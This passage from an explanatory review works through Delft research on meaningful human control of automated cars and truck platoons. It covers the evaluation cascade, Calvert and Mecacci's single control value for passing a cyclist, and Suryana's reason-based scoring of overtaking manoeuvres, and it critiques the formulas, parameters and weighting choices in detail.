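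They disagreed about the remedy. Some doubted that training could teach drivers to work with these systems, and thought responsibility should not lie with the driver at this point. Others preferred drivers to learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible for the car while the driver is still learning. The group considered "automation surprise", when a system does something its user did not expect, a serious problem. It urged manufacturers to make the systems intuitive, easy and even fun.

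The examiners also opposed making the monitoring of automation a key task for drivers or part of driver training. They thought that monitoring well takes extensive training and personal characteristics that not everybody has. If they are right, level 2 cars require a skill that only some buyers can learn. Eleven opinions from one country aren't enough to establish this, but the examiners know what ordinary learners can master, and their view fits the research on drivers' attention.

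If people differ this much, one score for "the driver" could be misleading, so the Delft group began to study personality. In an online questionnaire, the 120 participants on the whole trusted automated driving about equally, whatever their personality. The group then planned a large simulator study of how personality affects taking over from the automation, but the Covid-19 pandemic prevented it. To check the design, two researchers each ran the study only on themselves. Over 81 attempts they found a learning curve in keeping to the lane, so a driver's score for ability may also depend on when she takes the test.

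### The evaluation cascade

Heikoop's count describes what a job demands of drivers in general. The evaluation cascade rates the people around a particular system, and it includes designers and others as well as drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present it as a compressed version of a concept that policymakers and engineers can expand to suit their needs. The assessor gives each candidate a score on a six-point scale for four aspects:

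- **A:** the exercise of operational control over the vehicle
- **B:** human involvement
- **C:** the person's ability to understand and use the system
- **D:** the person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

C and D correspond to the two parts of tracing. A and B are preconditions, because human control requires something to operate the vehicle and a human to be involved.

For each aspect, from A to D, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reason that if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, the others matter less, since that person may already guarantee control. The lowest of these four scores is the final score for tracing.

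Their published example is again a dual-mode car. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 for each of the remaining aspects:

| Aspect | Score | Calculation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | – | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | lower of 5 and 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and use | 2 | lower of 4 and 2 | 2 |
| D. Moral responsibility | 2 | lower of 2 and 2 | 2 |

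The car therefore gets 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take this to show how hard it is for manufacturers to build meaningful human control into their cars. The high scores on the first two aspects came from the automation, while the people involved poorly understood the car's effects and their own responsibility.

Because the result can never rise from one step to the next, the final score is simply the lowest of the four:

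Tracing score = min(A, B, C, D)

Here each letter stands for the best score anyone achieved on that aspect. Reordering the aspects would change where the drop appears in the table, but not the final score.

Taking the lowest score has two advantages over averaging. An average would let firm control of the steering make up for people's poor understanding, giving the dual-mode car a score of 3.25. Averaging also requires the steps on the scale to be equal, while taking the lowest score doesn't. But taking the lowest score still assumes that a 3 for understanding is equivalent to a 3 for moral responsibility. If it isn't, the aspect with the lowest score may not be the weakest.

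The cascade can also hide improvements. If the manufacturer trained everyone until C rose to 5, the final score would stay at 2 until D improved as well. The published example may have a similar problem, because it isn't clear whether the 2 for moral responsibility is the best score anyone achieved or was carried down from C. If it was carried down, the people involved could have understood their responsibility perfectly and the table would still show a 2. A manufacturer would need to see the original scores to decide what to fix.

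Aspect A is also hard to apply to highly automated cars. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that the score for each aspect is the highest that any human agent receives. Taken literally, this rule would give a car that drives itself the lowest score for operational control, and therefore the lowest final score, however well its designers understood it. That contradicts their theory, in which people can have meaningful control without operating anything. In the published example they credit the automation with operational control, and an assessor applying the cascade to a driverless car would have to do the same.

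### Understanding in one person, responsibility in another

The order of the two steps causes a more serious problem. Suppose a designer knows that her company's car sometimes fails to detect stationary lorries, but she thinks crashes are the driver's responsibility. She scores 5 for understanding and 1 for moral responsibility. The driver fully accepts that he must answer for what his car does, but he believes it brakes for everything. He scores 1 for understanding and 5 for moral responsibility. Aspects A and B are both 5.

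| | C. Understanding and use | D. Moral responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The cascade takes the highest score in each column, 5 and 5, and gives a perfect 5 for tracing. Yet nobody meets both parts of the condition. The designer could warn people about the lorries but sees no reason to, and the driver would take more care if he knew about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a similar case, involving programmers and commanders, to explain why one person must meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and colleagues repeat this requirement in the paper that presents the cascade, but the cascade doesn't check whether anyone meets it.

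The remedy is to combine each person's scores before comparing people. The assessor takes the lower of each person's scores for C and D, and then the highest of those results:

Corrected tracing score = min(A, B, highest personal score)

In the invented case both personal scores are 1, so the corrected score is 1. The correction requires no extra information, because the assessor has already scored each person on each aspect.

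The original rule can overstate tracing but never understate it. The person with the best personal score has at least that score on both C and D, so the highest score in each column must be at least as high. The dual-mode car's 2 is therefore an upper limit. If the same person achieved both 2s, the corrected score is also 2; otherwise it may be lower. Santoni de Sio and colleagues' conclusion that the car does badly still holds after the correction, but a high score from the cascade would be unreliable without the individual ratings.

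### Would two assessors agree?

When Santoni de Sio and colleagues introduce the cascade, they hope to give "some quantitative ground" to an otherwise qualitative assessment. Later they call its result a "qualitative evaluation score" and contrast it with a quantitative approach that uses equations. The second description is more accurate, since a score of 2 out of 5 doesn't mean that people have 40% of full control.

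An assessor's judgements can still be useful if other assessors reach similar ones. The usual test is to have several people score the same cases independently and compare the results, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues report no such test. They credit the cascade to a 2019 publication, but the entry in their reference list leads to the accident review by Calvert and colleagues, which gave yes-or-no verdicts. The cascade more likely comes from *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which suggests an approach to putting meaningful human control into operation and gives four examples of its application. Such examples can test agreement only if at least two assessors score the same one.

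Agreement between assessors matters especially here because the final score can depend on a single judgement. If a second assessor gave the dual-mode car 5, 4, 4 and 3, the two assessors would agree about operational control and human involvement, but the final score would rise from 2 to 3.

Taking the highest score also turns random errors into an upward bias. If ten designers all deserve a 3 for understanding, and an assessor independently has a one in four chance of overrating each of them, the chance that at least one gets a 4 or more is about 94%. A large company would therefore tend to score better than a small one with equally competent staff, because the assessor has more people to overrate.

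### Truck platoons

The Delft group also applied tracing to truck platoons, in which several trucks drive close together and the ones behind automatically follow the leader. The trucks communicate wirelessly, so the followers can react almost instantly when the leader brakes. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel.

They also make it hard for the following drivers to do their job. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, consider a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. The driver is in the loop and is supposed to monitor the system, but the truck in front blocks nearly all of his view, and the gap is too short for him to react to a sudden hazard even if he is paying full attention.

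*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) analyses a fictional crash. Three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver expects the automation to change lanes, realises late that it may not, and swerves into the open lane. The swerve is too sharp for the second truck's automation to copy, so the system alerts its driver to take over. He has 1.5 seconds, or about 30 metres, to react, and his truck crashes into the roadworks with the third truck behind it.

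Calvert and colleagues find no one who satisfies the tracing condition. The lead driver avoided the roadworks but had misunderstood what the automation would do. The drivers behind him monitored their trucks correctly but had no time to act. The designers had built the automation for a certain operational design domain, which the trucks had left. The automation could pass operational control to the drivers, but they could not use it. This weakness existed before the crash, but nobody had noticed it.

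They give their verdict in words, without cascade scores, and the cascade might contradict it. Something operates the trucks throughout, and every truck has a driver, so A and B could both be 5. Suppose one of the designers understands the automation's limits perfectly and accepts responsibility for them, so she scores 5 for both C and D. Even the corrected cascade would then return 5, although nobody can keep the truck out of the roadworks.

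The contradiction arises because tracing has two meanings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it as requiring understanding, which the designer has. In the platooning example, Calvert and colleagues describe it as an agent's ability to exert control over the system, which the designer lacks once the trucks are on the road. Both are worth assessing, but a regulator would need to know which one a score measures.

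Aspect C is ambiguous in the same way, since it covers a person's ability both to understand the system and to use it. The driver of the following truck may know exactly what it will do and still be unable to stop it. When Calvert and colleagues discuss truck drivers, they separately consider the driver's ability to perform the task, knowledge of the system, knowledge of moral standards, and awareness of his own role and responsibility.

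An assessor can measure ability instead of rating it. In a simulator experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, 22 professional truck drivers took over from a platooning system. Drivers who had been monitoring the system took 2 to 3 seconds on average, and those who hadn't been monitoring it took more than 5. Even after taking over, they needed more than 10 seconds to engage fully in driving. The average attentive driver would therefore have been too late at the roadworks. Averages can also hide slow drivers. In another experiment, with car drivers, takeover times ranged from 2.8 to 23.8 seconds. An assessor who knows how much warning a system gives could estimate the share of drivers who would take over in time, and that estimate would be easier to check than a score from 0 to 5.

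A fictional platoon in the 2018 paper also shows why individual scores matter for blame. The lead driver ignores the planned motorway exit because of bad experiences with it, and tells nobody. A few drivers behind him notice in time, grab the wheel and take the exit. The rest follow him and get stuck in a provincial town, and the head of the company fires everyone who arrives late.

In their 2021 version of the story, Calvert and colleagues consider the lead driver to be in meaningful control. He had his reasons, the platoon responded to them, and he knew the others would follow. The drivers behind him had much less control. Their trucks would respond if they steered, but not to their plan to stay on the route, and they had very little time to notice the change and act. The cascade keeps only the highest score for each aspect, so the lead driver's good understanding would be credited to the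 whole platoon. An assessor would have to compare the drivers' individual scores to see that the company was wrong to treat all the late drivers alike.

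## How did Delft researchers compute a single value for human control?

The evaluation cascade covers only tracing, and an assessor assigns its scores. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, tried to calculate both tracking and tracing and combine them into one number. Their inputs were distances, speeds and a count of past mistakes. They built the calculation into a simulated car, which had to decide when to overtake a cyclist.

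The researchers began with two tree diagrams that divide the conditions into parts. Tracking branches into people, from the driver to society, and their reasons, ordered by the proximity scale. Tracing branches into knowledge and capacity on one side and moral awareness on the other. Knowledge comes from training, experience and reading the manual. Moral awareness covers generally accepted values and a person's grasp of their own role. Calvert and Mecacci did not think it feasible to turn all this into equations, since society's values alone would require extensive research. They therefore modelled a single manoeuvre and left out laws, norms and moral standards.

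### The cyclist and the car

The simulated car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way urban street. The car has SAE level 4 automation, so the automation controls when and how it passes. The cyclist rides at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 m/s (about 43 km/h). The model treats the car and cyclist as points and subtracts their widths from the lane width, which leaves 1.2 metres of free space.

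The cyclist sways around a line half a metre from the kerb:

Sideways movement = m₁ · sin(−t/5) + m₂ · M(t)

Here t is time, m₁ is 0.6, m₂ is 0.2, and M(t) is a random number between 0 and 1. The regular part alone moves the cyclist up to 0.6 metres to either side, so the sway is as wide as the free space in the lane.

The car has 60 seconds to pass the cyclist, divided into steps of a tenth of a second. It must gain 12 metres on the cyclist: 5 metres of following distance, 5 metres for its own length and a 2-metre buffer. At 8 m/s faster than the cyclist, this takes 1.5 seconds. Once the car starts to pass, it continues without reacting, even if the cyclist sways towards it. If the cyclist moves into its path, the model records a "bad experience". On a real street, this would be a collision unless the car took evasive action. The car goes through 200 such encounters and learns from each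 one.

### Tracking as safety plus travel time

The value for meaningful human control (MHC) is a sum without a unit:

MHC = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking is also a sum, of two reasons:

Tracking = R_safe + R_dur

R_safe is the reason to avoid causing an accident or making people feel unsafe. R_dur is the driver's reason to complete the route quickly. Calvert and Mecacci use Michon's terms to class R_safe as tactical and R_dur as strategic. They assume the car meets all operational reasons, such as carrying out the manoeuvre properly, and leave these out.

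The safety score depends on the car's speed and on the room it has on each side:

safety = [log(a₁ · w₁/v) + log(a₂ · w₂/v)] / b

R_safe = max(min(safety, 1), 0)

Here w₁ is the car's distance from the cyclist, w₂ is its distance from the centre line, and v is its speed. The parameters a₁, a₂ and b are for calibration. The second line keeps the score between 0 and 1. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra 10 centimetres matters much more when the car is almost touching the cyclist than when it is further away.

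The formula divides each gap by the speed, so a faster car needs more room to get the same score. This agrees with how people drive. *Drivers overtaking cyclists in the real-world* (2019), which uses recordings of everyday driving, found that drivers keep larger margins at higher speeds, and smaller ones when they pass with a vehicle coming the other way. But these are the margins drivers find comfortable, and cyclists may want more.

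The two gaps count equally, so for a given total width, the score is highest when the car is midway between the cyclist and the centre line. A regulator might consider hitting a cyclist worse than straying over an empty centre line, and want the first gap to count for more. Adjusting a₁ and a₂ would not achieve this, because a factor inside a logarithm only adds a constant to the score, without changing how much either gap matters.

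The travel-time score also has two parts:

R_dur = c₁ / T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁) · (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

The first part of the score falls as T, the time the car takes to pass the cyclist, increases. The second part falls as the car's speed v moves away from the desired speed v₀. The passing time gets 80% of the weight because c₁ is 0.8, and the formula takes the cube root of T because c is 3. At the desired speed, and with T in seconds, the car scores 1 if it takes one second to pass, 0.6 if it takes eight, and about 0.47 if it takes 27. Treating c as the index of the root makes sense because the score then reaches 1. If c multiplied a square root instead, a one-second pass would score only 0.47.

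### Tracing as knowledge times capacity

Tracing = Kn · Cap

Kn = d₁ + (1 − 1/k^h) · (1 − d₁)

Cap = d₂ + min(1 − q · n/k, 1) · (1 − d₂)

Kn stands for knowledge and Cap for capacity. The number of encounters so far is k, and n is how many of them were bad. The remaining symbols are parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | Calibration of the two gaps | 1 |
| b | Calibration of the safety score | 5 |
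| c | Sensitivity to passing time | 3 |
| c₁ | Weight of passing time against speed | 0.8 |
| d₁ | Base level of knowledge | 0.4 |
| d₂ | Base level of capacity | 0.5 |
| q | Influence of bad encounters | 2 |
| h | Sensitivity to experience | Not stated |

Suppose the car has had ten encounters, two of them bad. With h set to 1 for illustration:

Kn = 0.4 + (1 − 1/10) · 0.6 = 0.94

Cap = 0.5 + (1 − 2 · 2/10) · 0.5 = 0.8

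Tracing = 0.94 · 0.8 ≈ 0.75

The missing value of h makes a difference. If it were 0.5, knowledge would be 0.81 and tracing 0.65.

With these parameter values, the formula for capacity reduces to 1 − n/k, the share of encounters that went well. If every encounter went badly, capacity would be 0, so the base level of 0.5 is not a minimum.

Suppose the same car scores 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for travel time. Its total is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 2.15. Each of the three scores can reach 1, so the maximum is 3, and someone could read 2.15 as 72% of full human control even though this car would have hit two cyclists out of ten without evasive action.

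### When the car decides to pass

Calvert and Mecacci first state the decision rule in a simple form. The car overtakes if

Tracing · R_safe > R_dur

In the version for the simulation, they double the left-hand side:

2 · Kn · Cap · R_safe − R_dur > 0

They explain that the 2 balances the variables and has no physical meaning. It does affect behaviour, however, because it halves the safety score that the car needs before it will pass. Rearranging the rule gives this score:

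R_safe > R_dur / (2 · Tracing)

R_dur is high when the car has just reached the cyclist and falls while it waits. The car therefore becomes less demanding about safety the longer it is stuck. It also becomes less demanding as its tracing score rises:

| Safety score needed | After 8 seconds | After 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First encounter (tracing 0.40) | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| After ten encounters, two bad (tracing 0.75) | 0.40 | 0.31 |

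After ten encounters, the safety score the car requires has fallen to roughly half of what it was in the first, even though two of the encounters went badly. A lower requirement could be sensible for a skilled driver, who can pass safely through a gap that a learner should leave alone. But tracing is supposed to be about people, and this rule uses it as a confidence level for the car's own driving.

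The rule also has no fixed minimum for safety, so a long enough wait can justify a pass that the car would have rejected earlier. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules for conflicting reasons allow no such trade-off, but applying them here would produce a strange result. The wish to hurry would override safety, because the model classes a quick journey as strategic and safety as tactical, which makes hurrying the more distal reason. An assessor who instead treated safety as one of society's norms would get the opposite result.

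During each encounter the car also looks for the best combination of gap and speed:

Tracking(w₁ + c_p · n, v) → max

The term c_p · n corrects for past mistakes. With c_p at 0.01 metres, each bad encounter adds another centimetre to the gap. Tracing does not appear in this formula because it changes only between encounters.

### Two hundred encounters

As the car gained experience in the simulation, it had fewer bad encounters and passed the cyclist sooner, and the total value for human control rose. The car stayed at its desired speed throughout, because the distance to the cyclist mattered more in the optimisation. Calvert and Mecacci later write that travel time increased, but this must be a slip, since they report shorter times in their results and count the change as an improvement.

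Part of the rise in the total is built into the equations, because knowledge increases with every encounter even if the car drives no better. With h at 1, knowledge rises from 0.4 in the first encounter to 0.94 in the tenth and 0.997 in the last. If capacity stayed at 0.8 and neither reason improved, the total would still rise by nearly 0.5. Calvert and Mecacci attribute the upward trend to safety, travel time and the car's growing knowledge and capacity together. A second simulation with knowledge held constant would have shown how much of the rise came from better driving.

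The Delft researchers did not compare their car with one that used another method, because they thought the comparison would not be valid. Their decision is understandable for the moral part of the score, which other methods do not try to calculate. But they could have counted the bad encounters of a car that waits for a fixed gap. The cyclist's movements are partly random, so a fair comparison would also need repeated runs.

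### A negative safety score

The equations and parameter values do not reproduce these results. The car drives at 12 m/s and has 1.2 metres of free width. Even a gap of 1.2 metres divided by the speed is only 0.1, and the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative. For a car midway between the cyclist and the centre line, with 0.6 metres on each side, the safety score is −1.2 with natural logarithms and −0.52 with base-10 logarithms.

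The model raises negative scores to 0. The decision rule then becomes −R_dur > 0, which is never true because R_dur is always positive here. Under this rule, the car would follow the cyclist for the full 60 seconds in all 200 encounters, yet Calvert and Mecacci describe it overtaking, with safety scores that vary.

The safety score stays negative even if b divides only one of the logarithms or the division by speed is left out, because the two gaps add up to only 1.2 metres. The simulation may have used different units or parameter values from those in the paper. If a₁ and a₂ were 100, equivalent to measuring the gaps in centimetres, the car in the middle would score a plausible 0.64 with natural logarithms. That is only a guess, and h is also missing, so the equations and parameters are not enough to rerun the simulation.

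Readers can at least find such a problem when the equation is explicit. If an assessor misjudged a driver's understanding in the evaluation cascade, nothing in the table would reveal the mistake.

### Adding or multiplying

Calvert and Mecacci add tracking and tracing rather than multiplying them, and give them equal weights. They call both choices arbitrary and write that there is no evidence for or against either.

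The theory provides an argument against adding the scores. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on applying the theory to AI development, describes tracking and tracing as two necessary conditions. If both are necessary, a car with no tracing is not under meaningful human control, however well it tracks, yet the sum could still give that car 2 out of 3.

In an invented example, Car A responds well to people's reasons, but hardly anybody understands it. Car B drives less well, but the people responsible for it understand it much better.

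| | Tracking | Tracing | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| Car B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.60 |

Adding gives car A a slightly higher score, while multiplying gives car B a much higher one. A regulator who approved only the higher-scoring car would choose a different car depending on whether the formula adds or multiplies, a choice its inventors consider arbitrary.

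Within tracing, Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity, and they give a good reason. Knowing how to drive doesn't help someone who cannot move or give instructions, so knowledge without capacity should score zero. If tracking without tracing isn't meaningful human control, the same reasoning supports multiplying those two scores as well.

The weights are not really equal either. Tracking consists of two scores and tracing of one, so tracking can contribute twice as much. If another team added passenger comfort as a third reason, tracking could contribute three times as much, although nobody had decided that tracing should matter less. Averaging the tracking scores instead of adding them would prevent this.

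Multiplication only makes sense if a score of zero means that something is completely absent, which is hard to establish for knowledge. It also still lets a strong score make up for a weak one. With both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, a car with 0.9 for tracking and 0.4 for tracing gets 0.36, the same as a car with 0.6 for both. Taking the lower score, as the evaluation cascade does, or setting a separate minimum for each condition would avoid this.

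Adding tracking and tracing instead of multiplying them makes no difference to the simulated car, because neither the decision rule nor the optimisation uses the sum. Tracing is constant during an encounter, so the gap and speed that give the highest tracking also give the highest sum and product. The choice only affects people who use the final value to judge or compare cars.

### Nobody learns anything

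Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracing in terms of what a human understands, but in the simulation, k counts the car's encounters. By the 200th encounter, the knowledge score is close to 1, although no driver has learned anything and no designer has looked at what the car is doing.

Calvert and Mecacci refer to the knowledge of the "vehicle/driver", as if the two were interchangeable. The number of cyclists passed would be a crude but reasonable measure of experience for a person who overtakes manually, but for a car that drives itself, it measures how much practice the software has had.

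That practice could even make tracing worse, for the same reason Matthias worried about learning machines. After 200 encounters the car accepts safety scores that it would have rejected at the start, so it no longer behaves as it did when its designers released it. Unless somebody tracks the changes, the designers' understanding becomes more outdated with each encounter. A score for their knowledge should then fall as the car learns, and recover only when they review its behaviour.

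Calvert counts a car's learning as an improvement in control, as part of implicit proximal updating, on the assumption that learning makes the car better at following human reasons. If it does, tracking should rise, and the simulation's safety and travel-time scores already reflect that. Including the car's experience under tracing as well counts the same improvement twice. Capacity has a similar problem, because the share of successful passes is evidence of how well the car drives rather than of how well anyone understands it.

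Moral awareness, the other half of tracing, is missing altogether. Calvert and Mecacci simplify the model by presuming that the driver or the designers are aware of their role. Mathematically, this is the same as including a third factor and always setting it to its maximum:

Tracing = Kn · Cap · Moral awareness

In the worked example, a moral awareness of 0.5 would reduce tracing from 0.75 to 0.38, and a moral awareness of 0 would reduce it to 0. The group had good reason not to assume maximum moral awareness, because its own review of crashes had found that many manufacturers shielded themselves from blame.

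### A demonstration of a mechanism

Calvert and Mecacci anticipate much of this criticism. They describe the overtaking case as an arbitrary demonstration of how the approach works, and warn against reading too much into its absolute values. They started from arbitrary parameter values and adjusted them until the model was stable. They encourage other researchers to propose formulas better grounded in philosophy and psychology.

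In their abstract, the researchers go further and claim that the case "shows the validity" of the approach. At most, the simulation shows that a designer can write two human reasons into a car's decision rule and track how well the car serves them as it learns. It does not show that the score measures human control. That would require comparing the score with an independent judgement of how much control people had, and the simulation contains no people.

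The researchers defend such numbers as a way to make comparisons. People's values and reasons conflict, so no system can be 100% under meaningful human control. But we can still ask whether control has increased since an earlier moment, or whether one person is more aware of their moral role than another. The researchers write that answering with numbers may require arbitrary choices or psychometric methods, such as the questionnaires psychologists use to measure attitudes.

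Comparisons are a more realistic aim, but their results can still depend on the formula, as cars A and B show. A comparison is only secure if one car does at least as well as the other on every component. Its score would then be no lower whether the formula used a sum, a product or a minimum. On Calvert and Mecacci's account, the simulated car comes close to meeting this condition, since its later encounters were safer and quicker and fewer of them went badly. Their claim that the car improved therefore doesn't depend on adding tracking to tracing or require a single value for human control.

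Five years later, Calvert presented the 2020 paper mainly as a taxonomy of tracking and tracing, and said that research on quantifying control was ongoing and specific to each domain. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, still found no methods that directly evaluate whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful human control. The 2020 model could not evaluate that interaction because its car has no driver. It also gives the cyclist a position and a speed but no reasons, whereas a later Delft method for scoring manoeuvres includes the reasons of other road users.

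## How are the reasons of several road users turned into a score for each manoeuvre?

Suryana's Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), scores a manoeuvre by how well it serves a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. In the main example, taken from a real road, a Tesla driving itself stayed behind a slow cyclist because the road markings prohibited overtaking, while a human driver crossed the line and overtook.

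### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) invited 35 specialists in automated driving to an interview to find out which reasons matter, and 18 accepted. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

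The experts first answered open questions, such as what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Then they watched a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. At its current speed, the car will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, but it is catching up with a cyclist going half as fast. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. The opposite lane is empty. The researchers asked what everyone on the road would do next, why, and where their intentions might conflict.

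The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, from moral norms down through Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first. They were flexible about traffic law, depending on the context, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. *CARE-Drive* (2026), which reuses the scenario to test AI models, describes the main conflict as one between overtaking, which saves time and spares the cyclist the discomfort of being followed for long, and staying behind, which obeys the law. The cyclist's comfort and the passenger's hurry can therefore both count in favour of crossing the line.

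Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should put safety first but may deviate from the law, within limits, if following it strictly would undermine other important values. This is a reasonable summary of what the experts thought, but none of them worked for a public authority, so the policymaker's view did not come from anyone who writes or enforces traffic rules. The researchers also did not recruit anyone to represent cyclists, although seven of the 18 experts worked in the Netherlands and probably cycle.

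### From a reason to a number

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, reduced the list to one reason each for the policymaker and the driver, and a two-part reason for the cyclist. Each reason has a score of 1 as long as the car stays within a limit. Beyond the limit, the score falls towards 0:

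Score = e^(−0.2 · excess)

The excess is a number of metres or seconds, depending on the reason:

| Party | Reason | What counts as excess |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Keeping to the lane | Metres over the centre line |
| Driver | Getting there quickly | Seconds beyond 10 spent within 12 metres of the cyclist |
| Cyclist | Safety | Metres closer than 8 |
| Cyclist | Comfort | Seconds beyond 5 spent within 8 metres |

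The cyclist's overall score is safety times comfort. For example, if a car is 5 metres away and has been within 8 metres for 8 seconds, both parts are e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, and the cyclist's score is 0.30. (The supervision paper prints the safety formula with a sign reversed, so that the score would rise as the car came closer. The later paper on scoring manoeuvres has it the right way round.)

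The researchers took the limits from studies of how cyclists and drivers behave. They chose the exponential curve because it is simple and because people's sense of what is acceptable can change quickly once a situation crosses a threshold. The rate of 0.2 is adjustable, but using it for every reason means that one metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score to 0.82 and an eleventh second of waiting lowers the driver's score by the same amount. The studies don't show that these are equally bad.

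### An alarm above the planner

An automated car usually has a planner, which searches for a good path, and a controller, which accelerates, brakes and steers to follow it. The planner in this project adds up penalties for a path's length, roughness, closeness to obstacles and any use of forbidden areas, and looks for the path with the lowest total. Suryana and colleagues put a supervision layer above the planner and left the rest of the software largely unchanged.

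The layer calculates the three parties' scores at every time step. If any score falls below 0.7, the layer signals the planner to search for a new path. The planner can then temporarily lower the penalty on forbidden areas, so that its search includes paths through the oncoming lane.

In the simulation, a car without the layer stayed behind the cyclist, slowing down and speeding up again, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The driver's score fell almost to zero and the cyclist's also fell, while the policymaker's stayed at 1. With the layer, the driver's score set off the alarm after 11.5 seconds. The car briefly entered the oncoming lane, passed the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped during the pass, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

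A score falls to 0.7 when the excess reaches about 1.8. The driver's score reaches this level after nearly 12 seconds close behind the cyclist, which roughly matches the simulation. The policymaker's score reaches it only when the car is 1.8 metres over the line, about the width of a car. The cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within 6.2 metres. No car can keep that distance while passing on a two-lane road 7 metres wide, so every overtaking manoeuvre there takes the cyclist's score below 0.7, however careful it is. Suryana and colleagues' mathematical statement of the problem requires every score to stay at or above 0.7 throughout, but by their own formula the simulated pass could not have met this requirement on a road of that width.

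Suryana and colleagues make clear that the alarm also doesn't choose what the car does next. The car overtook because an engineer let the planner relax the traffic rules after an alarm. If the penalty for using the oncoming lane had stayed high, the same alarm could have led to another path behind the cyclist. The researchers also concede that a threshold does not capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or a hill that hides the road ahead. Their result shows that the layer can interrupt a plan that no longer suits one of the road users, but choosing a better plan requires another method.

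### Scoring whole manoeuvres

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, supply that method. The planner proposes several trajectories, meaning paths with a position and speed for each moment, and the method scores them as follows:

1. Score each reason at every time step, using formulas like those above.
2. Average each reason's scores over the whole trajectory.
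3. If a party has several reasons, combine them using weights that add up to 1.
4. Combine the parties' scores, again using weights that add up to 1.
5. Multiply the result by a balance factor, which depends on how evenly the weights are spread across the parties.

The planner then picks the trajectory with the highest score.

In the example, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each party has one reason and a weight of one third, which makes the balance factor 1. Passing with a small gap scores highest, and staying behind scores lowest.

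This result is uncomfortable because the researchers themselves describe the small-gap pass as favouring the driver, with limited concern for the cyclist and the policymaker, whereas the experts had put safety first. The formulas may explain it. With the 8-metre limit from the supervision layer, passing at 2 metres instead of 1 raises the cyclist's score at the closest point from 0.25 to 0.30. If the extra metre takes the car from 1 metre over the centre line to 2, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. With equal weights, the wider pass loses three times as much as it gains at that moment.

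Averaging over time also dilutes brief dangers. Even in a collision, where the distance is zero, the cyclist's safety score is 0.20, and one such second in a 20-second trajectory would lower the average by only 0.04. The planner has separate safeguards against collisions, so it wouldn't select a trajectory that hits anyone. But the cyclist's average could badly mislead someone who reads it as a measure of safety.

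### Changing one weight

Suryana and colleagues show the four totals only in a graph, so the party scores below are invented to match the totals' ranking under equal weights. The last three columns give the totals for different weights, before multiplying by the balance factor.

| Manoeuvre | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 0.6, others 0.2 | Policymaker 0.8, others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
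| Small-gap pass | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.82** | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Medium-gap pass | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Large-gap pass | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | **0.79** | 0.73 |
| Staying behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.89** |

Raising the cyclist's weight to 0.6 changes the choice to the large-gap pass. The switch is abrupt and happens when the weight passes about 0.43. Giving the driver a weight of 0.6 instead does not change the choice, because the small-gap pass was already best for the driver. The car stays behind the cyclist only if the policymaker's weight is very large.

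Suryana and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the weights. The small gap scored highest when the driver had the most weight, the large gap when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly. They do not mention any weights for which the medium gap alone scores highest, and in the invented example there are none. A weighted sum can reject a compromise under every possible weighting, even if no other option is better for everybody. In such a case, a regulator who wanted cars to choose the medium gap could not make them do so by adjusting the weights.

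### The balance function

Earlier Delft work argued that control suffers if a system leaves out a relevant person's reasons. The balance function is supposed to prevent this. It compares the actual weights w with ideal weights w*, which are normally equal:

B = (1 − D/L) · min(w/w*)

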